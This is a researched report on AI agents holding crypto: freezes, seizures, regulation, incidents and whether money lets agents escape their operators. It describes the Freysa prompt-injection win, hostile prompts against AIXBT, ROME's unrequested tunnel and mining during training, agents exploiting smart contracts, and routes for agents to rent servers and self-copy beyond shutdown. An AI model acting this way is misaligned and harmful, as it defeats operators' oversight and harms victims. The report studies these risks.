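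A court-ordered freeze can also be careless. On 23 March 2026, Circle blocked 16 business addresses under a sealed order in a US civil case, without warning the owners. One address belonged to a smart contract that moves tokens between Ethereum and another blockchain. Thousands of people with no connection to the case used it, and none could withdraw USDC to Ethereum, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. Circle soon unblocked one of the addresses, which held about 131,000 USDC, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*.

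An honest agent could also lose access to its money because of what strangers send it. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warns that an address may be at risk if stolen funds reach it. An agent that publishes its address can't stop people from sending it such funds. Blocks are hard to reverse. Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it has ever blocked, according to EMM Legal, and an agent without a principal has nobody to hire a lawyer for it.

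### How much have they frozen?

Tether had frozen over $7 billion in 73 countries by November 2026, according to 채. In April, Tether put the total at $4.4 billion, The Defiant reported. Much of the increase came from a single theft.

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6 billion from Binance, a crypto exchange. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than 1.5 billion USDT and Circle froze $823 million in USDC. They froze most or all of it within an hour of the alarm, according to the timeline in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026).

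Circle had frozen far less than Tether, about $110 million at fewer than 500 addresses, according to data that MEXC, another exchange, republished in spring 2026. By late November, Circle had frozen over $1.1 billion from the Binance theft alone. The spring data put Tether's total at only $1.6 billion, well below Tether's own figure, perhaps because Tether also counts tokens it has since destroyed or released.

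Circle acted so quickly in October that it doesn't seem to always wait for a court. Its *Stablecoin Access Denial Policy* also refers to blocks that a security incident requires, which may explain the speed.

Even this very fast response froze or seized only about 44% of the $6.43 billion stolen, or roughly $2.8 billion, according to an estimate by the tracing firm Elliptic reported in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said recovering more depends on finding the money at exchanges in time, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

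A freeze also doesn't give the money back. According to *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone, 2026), the US Justice Department asked a court on 23 November for ownership of the $1.1 billion in USDC. Until the court decides, neither the hackers nor Binance can spend it.

Announcing a seizure before freezing the wallets can give the owner time to move the money. In June 2023 Israel published a seizure notice for wallets linked to one man. Tether left 34 of the 39 addresses unfrozen until March 2024, and more than $34.6 million in USDT left the wallets after the notice, according to a Senate Democratic staff report described in EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026). In April 2026, by contrast, Tether froze about $344 million tied to Iran's central bank before the US Treasury published the sanctions, according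 to Spark.

### What does the GENIUS Act require?

U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) makes the ability to freeze a condition of issuing stablecoins in the United States. An issuer must have the technology to obey any "lawful order", and must actually obey it. The Act defines this as a final and valid requirement under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, that meets three conditions:

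- it requires the issuer to seize, freeze, destroy or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins
- it identifies the stablecoins or accounts with "reasonable particularity"
- the law allows somebody to seek a review or appeal.

So a police officer's email is not a lawful order, and neither is a request from a company that has lost control of its agent. An order under a state's commercial law may also fall outside the definition, though a US issuer would still have to obey a state court with power over it. Tether's voluntary freezes go beyond the minimum the Act sets.

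The Act exempts some transactions that individuals make with their own self-custodied wallets, but only from the section on who may issue and sell stablecoins. The duty to obey lawful orders is in a different section, so holding USDC in a self-custodied wallet doesn't protect it from a freeze.

Regulators are still writing the detailed rules. The OCC issued its main rule in October 2026, and both the rule and the Act take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). A separate rule will cover money laundering and sanctions. The Treasury proposed it in April 2026 in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

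The Treasury's proposal would require stablecoin issuers to obey orders about tokens anywhere in circulation, including those held by people who never deal with the issuer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. This matters for agents because issuers' direct customers are mostly exchanges and other large companies, so a duty limited to them would miss almost every agent's wallet.

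The proposal also repeats the "reasonable particularity" condition, which may protect issuers from some liability, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026). Under this condition, anyone who wants a freeze has to identify the tokens or the wallet. An order to freeze "the agent's money" would probably not be enough if the agent had addresses nobody had linked to it.

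Foreign issuers such as Tether must cooperate to reach US customers. From January 2027, exchanges and similar firms may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and will obey lawful US orders. From 18 July 2028, these firms may generally offer only stablecoins from issuers with US approval, according to a Treasury proposal in the Federal Register. Neither rule stops an agent abroad from using a stablecoin whose issuer ignores US courts.

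### Why seizing bitcoin or ether means getting the key

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. Each network's software tracks balances, and it contains no list of blocked addresses and no role like Circle's blocklister. Marino and Juels point out that someone would need to control most of a network's computers to halt transactions.

Investigators therefore look for the private keys. In February 2022 US agents seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. They had used a search warrant to get into a suspect's online storage, where they found a file containing the keys. They then used the keys to move the bitcoin to a government wallet.

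The same method would work against an agent whose key is on an ordinary server. A court could order the hosting company to hand over a copy of the disk, and the police could then use the key to transfer the money to a wallet they control. They would have to do this before the agent's software, or anyone else with the key, moved the money.

If the agent's key is in an enclave, copying the machine's disk won't give a court access to the ether, and shutting down the machine would leave the ether stuck at its address. The court would have a better chance if it ordered whoever can approve updates to the agent's program to release a version that pays the money to the court. That person might go to prison for contempt if they refused. If nobody can update the program, there is nobody to whom the court can give this order.

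The ledger shows where stolen bitcoin or ether goes, so an exchange can recognise it on arrival and block the customer's account. Thieves split and convert the money to avoid this. The North Korean hackers who stole from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 quickly converted some of the proceeds to bitcoin, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

### Custodial wallets and smart contracts

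A court can freeze a custodial wallet much as it would a bank account, by ordering the company with the keys to stop signing payments. After the Binance theft, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). The order has to reach a company that will obey it, which can be harder when the company is abroad. An exchange in a country that ignores such orders could let the customer withdraw.

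An agent can also put its money into a smart contract, for example to lend it out. If the money is USDC, Circle can block the contract's address, but this also blocks everyone else's USDC in the contract. If the money is ether, whether it can be frozen depends on the contract's code. Some contracts let their developers pause withdrawals or change the code, and a court can order them to do so, but other contracts have no such controls.

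US courts have considered whether the government can sanction a contract of the second kind. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash and listed the addresses of its smart contracts, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. Six people who had used Tornado Cash sued.

In November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the Tornado Cash users who had challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody could keep others from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts. Even the developers couldn't shut them down, and North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The court therefore held that these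 contracts were not property the Treasury could block under that law. It acknowledged that criminals' use of such software was a problem but left it to Congress to change the law.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025 and argued that this ended the case. A Texas district court disagreed because the Treasury could list it again. In April the court declared the original listing unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The Treasury kept its separate sanctions on Roman Semenov, one of the founders.

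*Van Loon* offers limited protection. It binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it covers only contracts that nobody can change. It also applies only to the program, not to the money in it. If a sanctioned company's agent put ether into such a contract, the ether would still belong to the company, and Americans who dealt with the company could still be breaking the law. The ruling also doesn't stop Circle from obeying an order to block a contract's USDC.

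### When a network itself steps in

The people who run a blockchain can change its rules, and they have done so a few times to take money without the owner's private key.

The first well-known case was on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake in The DAO, an investment fund built as a smart contract, and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, into a second contract. The code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. Some people objected that this broke the promise of an unchangeable ledger. They kept running the old software, and their version still exists as Ethereum Classic.

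Validators on the Sui blockchain, who run the computers that approve its transactions, responded faster to a theft in May 2025. After a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, they refused to process payments from the thief's addresses. This froze about $160 million, but the thief had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Validators with about 91% of the voting power then approved a software change that moved the frozen money to a new wallet so that Cetus could compensate its users.

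In a third case, following the Binance theft, Arbitrum's Security Council moved some of the stolen assets without the hackers' private key, according to Basis Desk. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, and its council is a small elected group that can change the system in an emergency. The assets it moved are probably only a small part of the roughly $2.8 billion total, since Circle and Tether froze at least $2.3 billion of it.

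A large theft doesn't always lead to such a response. Ethereum's developers did not reverse the $1.5 billion Bybit theft, though some people called for it. Ethereum was much bigger than in 2016, and its users had already made many other transactions with the money. Sui has only about a hundred validators, so they could agree within hours.

An agent's principal can't count on this kind of help. In all three cases, the thieves had taken tens of millions of dollars or more, and many influential people wanted the money back. A network probably wouldn't change its rules over an agent's $10,000.

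### A court order against $10,000

Suppose US prosecutors suspect a company of using an agent to sell fake market reports. The agent has $4,000 in a custodial account at a US exchange. It also has a self-custodied wallet with $3,000 in USDC and $3,000 in ether. The prosecutors ask a federal court to freeze all of it.

| Holding | Who has to act? | If the money is still there | If the agent moves the money first |
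|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 in the custodial account | The exchange | The exchange blocks the account | The exchange has a record of the withdrawal, but no longer has the money |
| $3,000 in USDC | Circle | Circle blocks the address | Circle can block the new address, if the order covers it |
| $3,000 in ether | The company, or anyone else with the key | The ether is safe only if they obey | The ether is safe only if they can control the new address |

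If no money has moved, the order reliably secures $7,000. The company can transfer the other $3,000, which is in ether, to the court if it has a copy of the key, but if the key is in an enclave, it may only be able to shut the agent down.

Suppose the order takes two days. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the agent could use any of about 14,400 blocks to empty the wallet of USDC in a single payment. The $4,000 may take longer to withdraw, because the exchange has to approve the withdrawal and could hold it for review.

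If the agent only moves the USDC to a new address, anyone can see on the ledger where it went. But if the order names just the old address, the prosecutors may have to go back to the court, and the agent could move the money again while they wait. If the agent trades the USDC for ether, Circle can no longer help, because the USDC now belongs to somebody else, who may have done nothing wrong. In the worst case, the prosecutors can't use the order to freeze or seize any of the $10,000 through the exchange or Circle.

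This assumes that the agent, or a person running it, knows that a freeze is coming. An agent that doesn't know may leave its money where it is, which is why prosecutors often ask a court to keep such orders secret. The delay could also be shorter if the agent held USDT instead, because Tether might freeze it at the prosecutors' request without waiting two days for a judge. But Tether would probably treat a $3,000 balance less urgently than a billion-dollar theft.

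If the prosecutors can identify the company and win their case, a court can also make it pay $10,000 from its bank account rather than the wallet. The agent's speed matters most when nobody can find its principal, or when the principal has no other money.

### Why do agents use a coin that a company can freeze?

Nearly all x402 payments are in USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze. This seems to conflict with the idea that crypto puts an agent's money beyond anyone's control. But an honest agent benefits more from a stable price than from protection against a court, and few agents are likely ever to have their funds frozen.

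Criminals also favor stablecoins, even though they face a much higher risk of having their funds frozen. Stablecoins accounted for 84% of the value of illicit crypto transactions in 2025, according to a Chainalysis estimate cited by the FATF. Marino and Juels take the popularity of stablecoins among launderers as a sign that freezes have limits. A launderer, or an agent, can keep its savings in something else and hold stablecoins only briefly. So the share of payments in USDC doesn't show how much of agents' wealth Circle could freeze.

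Circle's power to block addresses also does little for a principal whose own agent is misbehaving. If a company's agent starts wasting its USDC, the company can ask Circle to block the agent's address, but Circle's policy is to wait for a court order. The company would have to persuade a judge that it should control the money, and the agent could keep spending until the judge decided.

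## What have agents done with the crypto they could spend?

Agents have tipped strangers, hired people for odd jobs and lost large sums to mistakes and attackers. Many projects also advertise agents that trade for profit, but there is little evidence that these agents trade well or always work without a person's help. Marino and Juels treat all four cases below except Freysa, a public contest, as early evidence of new kinds of AI harm.

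| Case | Cause | Who could sign payments? | What came back? | Who bore the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | The agent's error | The agent's software, and probably its owner | None of the tokens | The owner, who had received the tokens free |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | An outsider's attack | Unclear, but access to the agent's dashboard was enough | Apparently nothing | Unclear. The developer reported no impact on the project |
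| Freysa, November 2024 | An attack that the contest invited | The contest's software, once the AI model approved | Nothing, because the winner kept the prize | Mostly the players who had paid to enter |
| ROME, reported in December 2025 | Conduct nobody asked for | Unknown | No coins reported. The computing time was gone | Alibaba |

### Lobstar Wilde's $300 tip

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. It also had an X account and access to trading services. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its goal was to become a millionaire. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published as pashpashpash, says he told it to be itself and have fun.

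As with Truth Terminal, strangers soon launched a memecoin in the agent's name. They gave its wallet 5% of the supply of the token, LOBSTAR, and directed trading fees there too. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged on X and sent it to them with a mocking post.

Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call was longer than 200 characters. Pash had to start a new session, which erased the agent's working memory, including its knowledge that it already had about 52 million LOBSTAR. He told it to catch up by reading its old conversations, which restored its habit of tipping beggars but not its knowledge of its wallet balance.

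On 22 February an X user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR tokens and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook the 52 million tokens it found for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

Accounts differ on how much that was worth. Pash says roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor says $441,000 for about 53 million tokens. Both figures imply a price of 0.8 to 0.9 cents a token. The agent's own post, which ForkLog quotes, put the sum at "a quarter million dollars", which implies about half a cent a token. The price was moving fast, so the agent may have used an older one. It may also have been wrong, since the same post said it had meant to send four dollars, when the man had asked for 4 SOL.

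The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and got around $40,000, or 9% of the paper value, probably because there were too few buyers. That amount is closer than the paper value to what the agent could have raised in a quick sale. A patient seller might have done better, because LOBSTAR's price later rose until the same tokens were worth almost $550,000 on paper.

Marino and Juels write that the mistake pushed up the price of SOL by 32%, but this seems to be a slip. In CoinDesk's *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, Godbole (2026) reports that it was LOBSTAR that rose 32%. All the LOBSTAR in existence was worth about $9 million, so a popular joke could easily move its price by a third, whereas SOL was worth tens of billions of dollars.

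Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The public ledger confirms the transfer, but the explanation for it comes from Pash, whose agent gained from the attention. People who came to laugh also traded LOBSTAR, and the fees helped raise the wallet's value above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Still, Pash's explanation is detailed and describes an ordinary kind of software failure.

The agent also deliberately paid people about $500 each to carry out tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone, or walking towards a mountain in Utah until they had to climb. It refused to pay three people who had faked their evidence with AI-generated images or pictures from a web search. So an agent with a modest sum could find strangers to carry out physical tasks and check, at least roughly, that they had done them.

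### AIXBT and Freysa: taking the money without the key

AIXBT posts market tips on X and has its own memecoin. At 2 am UTC on 18 March 2025, a hacker got into the dashboard its developer used to run it and stole 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, according to Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH*.

It is unclear whether the hacker fooled the AI model. The developer, known as rxbt, said the hacker had queued two malicious "replies", but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes two fraudulent prompts that told the agent to transfer the money. If they were prompts, the model followed the hacker's instructions, and a better model would help prevent such thefts. A better model would not help if they were replies, because the hacker would then have written the agent's output, and the payment software may have acted on it without any input from the model.

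Either way, the hacker could make the agent pay through the dashboard without the private key. A thief who steals the login to a company's bank account has much the same power, but the bank may still put a hold on the payment. rxbt said the loss had "no impact on us", which does not establish whose ether it was.

In the Freysa contest, players could attack an AI agent only by paying to send it chat messages. The agent controlled a prize pool, and anyone who persuaded it to release the money could keep it. The organisers had published the model's instructions, which forbade it to release the money. But the model could also call a function that made the transfer, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, so the ban depended on how well the model understood it.

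The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500. The organisers put 70% of the fees into the pool, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. Some players appealed unsuccessfully to trust between humans and AI. The winner, p0pular.eth, told the model that the function for releasing money was also the one for accepting it, then offered a $100 donation. The model approved the donation and paid out the whole pool, $47,316.05.

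That was one success in 482 attempts by 195 players, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The agent refused 481 attempts but lost everything it had on the next one. By then a message cost $449.22, which probably discouraged many players. Attackers pay nothing to try to manipulate an agent that reads replies on X.

The players had agreed to the rules, so nobody was robbed. At the stated prices, their fees would have added about $39,000 to the pool, and the organisers may have supplied the rest as starting money. Freysa ran on a 2024 model, and the same trick may not work on newer ones.

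### ROME's unrequested mining

Teams at Alibaba trained ROME, an AI model, to carry out programming tasks. They did this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report, describes what happened on the training servers.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers. They included probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a bad network setting or an intruder, but the violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which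 the model was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the commands responsible.

In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer get in. In others, it used the graphics chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been instructed to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

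This is good evidence that the model started the mining, because the team first looked for an outside cause and then matched two independent sets of records. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trying to make money. The report calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is a step towards some other goal, but the report doesn't identify a goal that mining would have served or quote any model reasoning that explains the behaviour.

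The model may simply have repeated mining commands it saw in training. The team built training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and from commands that people had posted on developer forums. The model may also have tried mining because reinforcement learning makes a model try many things, some of them useless.

Mining software normally needs an address to send the reward to, and knowing that address would help decide between these explanations. An address copied from example code would suggest imitation. If the model had created a new address and saved its key, that would suggest a plan. *Let It Flow* doesn't report an address or a sum, or give any sign that the model ever had coins it could spend.

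Marino and Juels say the agent opened covert tunnels "in order to mine crypto". The technical report lists the tunnel and the mining as separate incidents and does not state that the tunnel was for mining. It does establish that Alibaba paid for computing power that a model diverted from its own training, and that the first warning came from the firewall.

### How many agents really trade?

The four cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show what agents usually do. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) looked more broadly in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. Zhao is affiliated with IC3, an academic research group on blockchains, and with the crypto company Ava Labs. Yu and Sui work at the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital.

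The researchers began with more than 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, from one database of traded tokens and another of venture funding. Most of these projects sell computing power, data or developer tools. The researchers kept the 1,035 that claim to use AI for investing on a blockchain, then picked ten of those by hand, favouring the largest of each type.

Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two moved customers' deposits between lending and savings schemes, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Giza, one of the two that moved deposits, reported 30,000 agents managing about $6.9 million in November 2025, or roughly $230 each.

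The three projects that actively traded had all published their wallet addresses, but the researchers still could not tell whether software had decided on a trade or a person had signed it.

The paper concludes that the "vast majority" of agents do not trade autonomously, but its sample of ten hand-picked projects is too limited to support that claim. Interviews with two companies that supply the software for many such agents lend it some support. The team behind ElizaOS said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The team behind Virtuals, where people had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, said few of them were advanced at carrying out trades. Both teams had a commercial reason to say the opposite. But they were describing the agents of 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

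### Who lost the $191.7 million?

Yu and colleagues also calculated gains and losses for people who bought the tokens of 11 agent projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal's GOAT. Together, 925,323 wallets had lost $191.7 million by the end of February 2026. At the height of the boom, in early 2025, they had been more than $2.4 billion ahead on paper.

The $191.7 million is a net figure, gains minus losses. About 259,000 wallets made money, and the most successful 1% of those, 2,590 wallets, took $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. The winners therefore gained about $2.2 billion in total, and the 575,246 losing wallets must have lost about $2.4 billion. The 2,590 wallets are about 0.3% of all wallets, not the top 1% as the paper's summary says.

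Most people lost very little, with a median result between zero and a loss of $30 in each of the 11 projects. Aiccelerate DAO had only 1% of the wallets but accounted for about $166 million of the net loss.

A few wallets also have a large effect on the total. The biggest losers in four of the projects lost $273 million between them, and without those four wallets the holders as a group would have gained about $81 million. Without the biggest winner, who made $158.2 million, the net loss would have been about $350 million.

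Some of these wallets may not belong to investors. The researchers used each wallet's end-of-day balance and counted every increase as a purchase at that day's price. Somebody who received $1,000 of free tokens and later sold them for $400 would appear to have lost $600. An exchange or a project's founder could show a huge loss on this measure without having paid for the tokens. The finding that 62% of wallets lost money depends less on a few very large wallets, though free tokens could distort it too.

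Holders took these losses because the projects' tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, compared with 54% for SOL, and not because the agents traded badly. The projects' own investment wallets were $34.3 million ahead in total, though much of this was in small tokens that would be hard to sell at the quoted price. The token of an agent called Axelrod was worth $22.7 million at its peak, while the wallet that Axelrod traded with never held more than $2,244. The token's buyers were betting on how much attention Axelrod would attract, as buyers of GOAT had done with Truth Terminal.

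### How much could an agent steal?

An agent that is poor at trading might still get money by exploiting bugs in smart contracts. Researchers have measured this ability on copies of real blockchains, where an agent can take simulated money without harming anyone.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues published one such test, SCONE-bench, in December 2025, as part of research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS. They gave ten AI models 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *CyberChainBench*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the best result.

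| Test | Targets | Help the agents had | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, all past thefts | 405 contracts robbed in 2020–2025 | Every contract had a known flaw, and each model had eight tries | $550.1 million, from 207 contracts |
| Xiao and colleagues, recent thefts | 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended | Every contract had a known flaw | Up to $4.6 million, from 19 contracts |
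| Xiao and colleagues, new contracts | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | None of the contracts was known to be vulnerable | $3,694, from two contracts |
| Huang and colleagues, best agent | 200 past thefts | The type of flaw and the function that contained it | $57.4 million |

The largest sums come from the easiest conditions, in which a model may have read about the past thefts during training because many are described on public websites. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues also reported a total for only the thefts that happened after the models' training data ended, which was $4.6 million, down from $550.1 million. Much of the drop is due to the smaller number of contracts, and the models still took money from more than half of them. Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million.

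The same few large targets make trends hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the models' takings from recent thefts doubled every 1.3 months over a year, but that rate depends heavily on which models robbed the two richest contracts. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 captured on average 44% of what the original thief had made and the older GPT-5.4 captured 43%, but GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in total and GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million.

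The agents that Huang and colleagues tested also skipped much of the work, because they already had the flaw's location. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes another test, EVMbench, built from 120 flaws that human auditors had found. EVMbench's developers concluded that the main difficulty was finding a flaw, more than building the attack. When Huang and colleagues asked agents to find the flaws themselves, the best one scored 37.5%.

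The search of 2,849 new contracts is therefore the most realistic of these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found the same two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 and would have earned a real thief a profit of $218. That is a poor return, but the search was crude, and a thief could have saved money by skipping unpromising contracts. One of the flaws would have yielded about $2,500 when the researchers ran the test, but nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when more money was at stake.

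A real agent would face some obstacles that the tests removed. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a million ether, or a million of the equivalent coin, while an agent with an empty wallet would have to borrow whatever an attack needed. Nobody competed with the agents for the money or tried to stop them. But attacking a known flaw cost only $2.39 a case for GPT-5.5 and $0.37 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which still took $44.7 million. Stronger models have come out since both tests, so the success rates are probably higher now.

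Both new flaws put money at risk outside the simulation. The researchers could not reach the developers of either contract. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in the first contract and returned it to its owners. A real attacker found the second flaw four days after the AI models did and took about $1,000.

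## Does money of its own free an agent from the people who run it?

Money alone does not free an agent from the people who run it. An agent with money still runs on somebody's computer, and whoever controls that computer can switch the agent off. But an agent that can pay for a second computer, from a host its principal doesn't know about, no longer depends on the first. Its independence therefore depends largely on what it can buy without a person's help and whether it can earn enough to keep buying it.

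### A pyramid scheme that nobody can close

Marino and Juels argue that crypto opens three routes to harm that do not exist when an agent has only ordinary money. They call these autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, and illustrate all three with one story. A person tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, which pays early members with later members' money.

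"Autonomy" here means nobody can easily stop or undo what the agent does on a blockchain. No bank can close the contract, and the agent can spend the proceeds on other harmful projects. Even if someone shuts the agent down, the contract may keep taking money from new victims. Marino and Juels also include activity that looks innocent, such as ordinary crypto trading by an agent that will later spend its profits on computers for a cyberattack.

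"Anonymity" is possible because addresses carry no names. Investigators may be unable to trace the pyramid scheme to the agent that wrote it, and so unable to stop it from writing another. They may not even realise that an AI was responsible, which makes it hard to tell how common such schemes are.

"Automaticity" is about the people an agent might recruit. Criminals tend not to trust each other, and they can't sue a partner who refuses to pay. A smart contract solves this by paying automatically. At one point in the story, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract offering a bounty for killing them. A person could try to claim the bounty without knowing that an AI had offered it, perhaps long after the agent had stopped running. But the contract needs an outside data source to report a death, and whoever runs that source could refuse.

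Marino and Juels concede that exchanges and stablecoin issuers keep some control, and that some contracts have "escape hatches" that let a developer intervene. They also concede that AI errors and misaligned goals may be easier to fix than they fear. Another objection is that AI agents would only be committing familiar crypto crimes. Marino and Juels answer that agents can work at a much larger scale than people, make different kinds of mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

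The third objection seems right about the pyramid scheme itself. People have already run one, Forsage, through smart contracts, and in 2022 US regulators charged 11 people over it. An agent makes such a case harder only when the authorities can't find anyone to charge. In Marino and Juels's story, they could look for the person who told the agent to increase its holdings.

More broadly, they propose treating access to crypto as a "dangerous capability", an ability that developers should test for because it could contribute to great harm. Evaluators already test whether models can acquire resources, and acquiring crypto is much the same because it buys so many goods and services. Crypto is also useful for almost any goal, so an agent with an unrelated task might seek it as an intermediate step, whether or not its developers gave it a wallet.

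### Is a wallet enough to make an agent unstoppable?

In the extreme case, nobody can shut the agent down. Allen and colleagues call this an "unstoppable autonomous agent", and it may also have a crypto wallet, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restricted environment and copy itself.

The same survey rejects the common marketing claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. In its terms, an agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and "execution autonomy" if it can keep running when people try to tamper with it or shut it down. Today's agents have a lot of the first but not necessarily any of the second. A wallet automates payments but provides neither kind of autonomy.

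These two positions are compatible, because a wallet is optional in the definition of an unstoppable agent. TEE_HEE had a key that no human could read, but its developers could still unplug the machine. A computer worm, which spreads by copying itself from one machine to another, can be very hard to stop even though it has no money.

Money can indirectly make an agent harder to shut down, by letting it rent servers that its operator doesn't control. Suppose an agent uses its wallet to rent a server from another company and starts a copy of itself there. The operator can still switch off the original, but now has to find the copy and persuade the other company to act.

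### What can crypto buy without an identity check?

An agent needs computing power and a model to run. To build anything lasting, it also needs a way to own property and make agreements, and someone to look after physical equipment.

| What the agent needs | Can it buy this with crypto and no identity check? | Who can take it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Sometimes. Many hosts want a name or a card, but some sell to agents for stablecoins. | The host |
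| An AI model | Often. Some services take crypto, and many models are free to download. | The developer, unless the agent has its own copy |
| Legal standing | No. It has to use a person's or a company's. | That person or company, or a court |
| Physical assets | Only through someone who takes delivery | Whoever has the assets |

Renting a server used to be a serious obstacle. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, breaks self-replication into tasks such as obtaining resources and setting up a copy on a new computer. Allen and colleagues report that the models could often start servers from cloud providers but struggled with identity verification.

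A better model might get past some checks, but it doesn't need to if a seller has none. Conway Cloud, a hosting service launched in 2026, treats AI agents as customers. According to BestHub's *Automaton*, an agent without a human account can start a server there, use leading AI models, register a web domain and pay for it all in stablecoins. Agents might also rent computing power through crypto networks where people offer their own graphics chips, though the owners can still unplug them at any time. Allen and colleagues say these networks can be much cheaper than a cloud company and suit small jobs, such as running a model.

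The choice of model affects who else can intervene. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on computers they control. An agent built on one of these models can move its memory and money, but not the model. If the company cuts off access, the agent has to find another model.

An agent with its own money can become independent of the people who run it more easily if it can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free without giving a name. No developer can switch off the downloaded copy, and the agent has to pay only for hardware. The agent may be less capable after switching models, though open-weight models have been improving quickly.

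An agent that controls a crypto wallet can't use the money to buy legal standing directly. The law doesn't recognise the agent as the owner of the money or as a party to a contract, so it could not sue a host that took $5,000 in advance and then provided nothing. An escrow contract can partly make up for this when the agent buys a file or a calculation that a program can check, but not when it buys a promise to maintain a machine.

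The agent could instead pay a person to own a company on its behalf, much as the Truth Collective holds Truth Terminal's assets. That person would have to pass the identity checks and could later refuse to cooperate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would make such dependence compulsory by requiring every agent to have a responsible legal person. It would also require every copy to be registered when it is created, and would limit what agents could spend on copies. A host outside the system could still sell to an unregistered agent, so the proposal would work only if most hosts joined.

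Physical assets also require a person. Lobstar Wilde's $500 errands show that an agent can find people to do things in the real world, and an agent could also order a computer online. But somebody would have to receive the computer, plug it in and pay the electricity bill, and that person could keep it or sell it. The agent would do better to pay them monthly than all at once, because someone paid monthly would lose income by switching the computer off.

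### Can an agent copy itself without paying?

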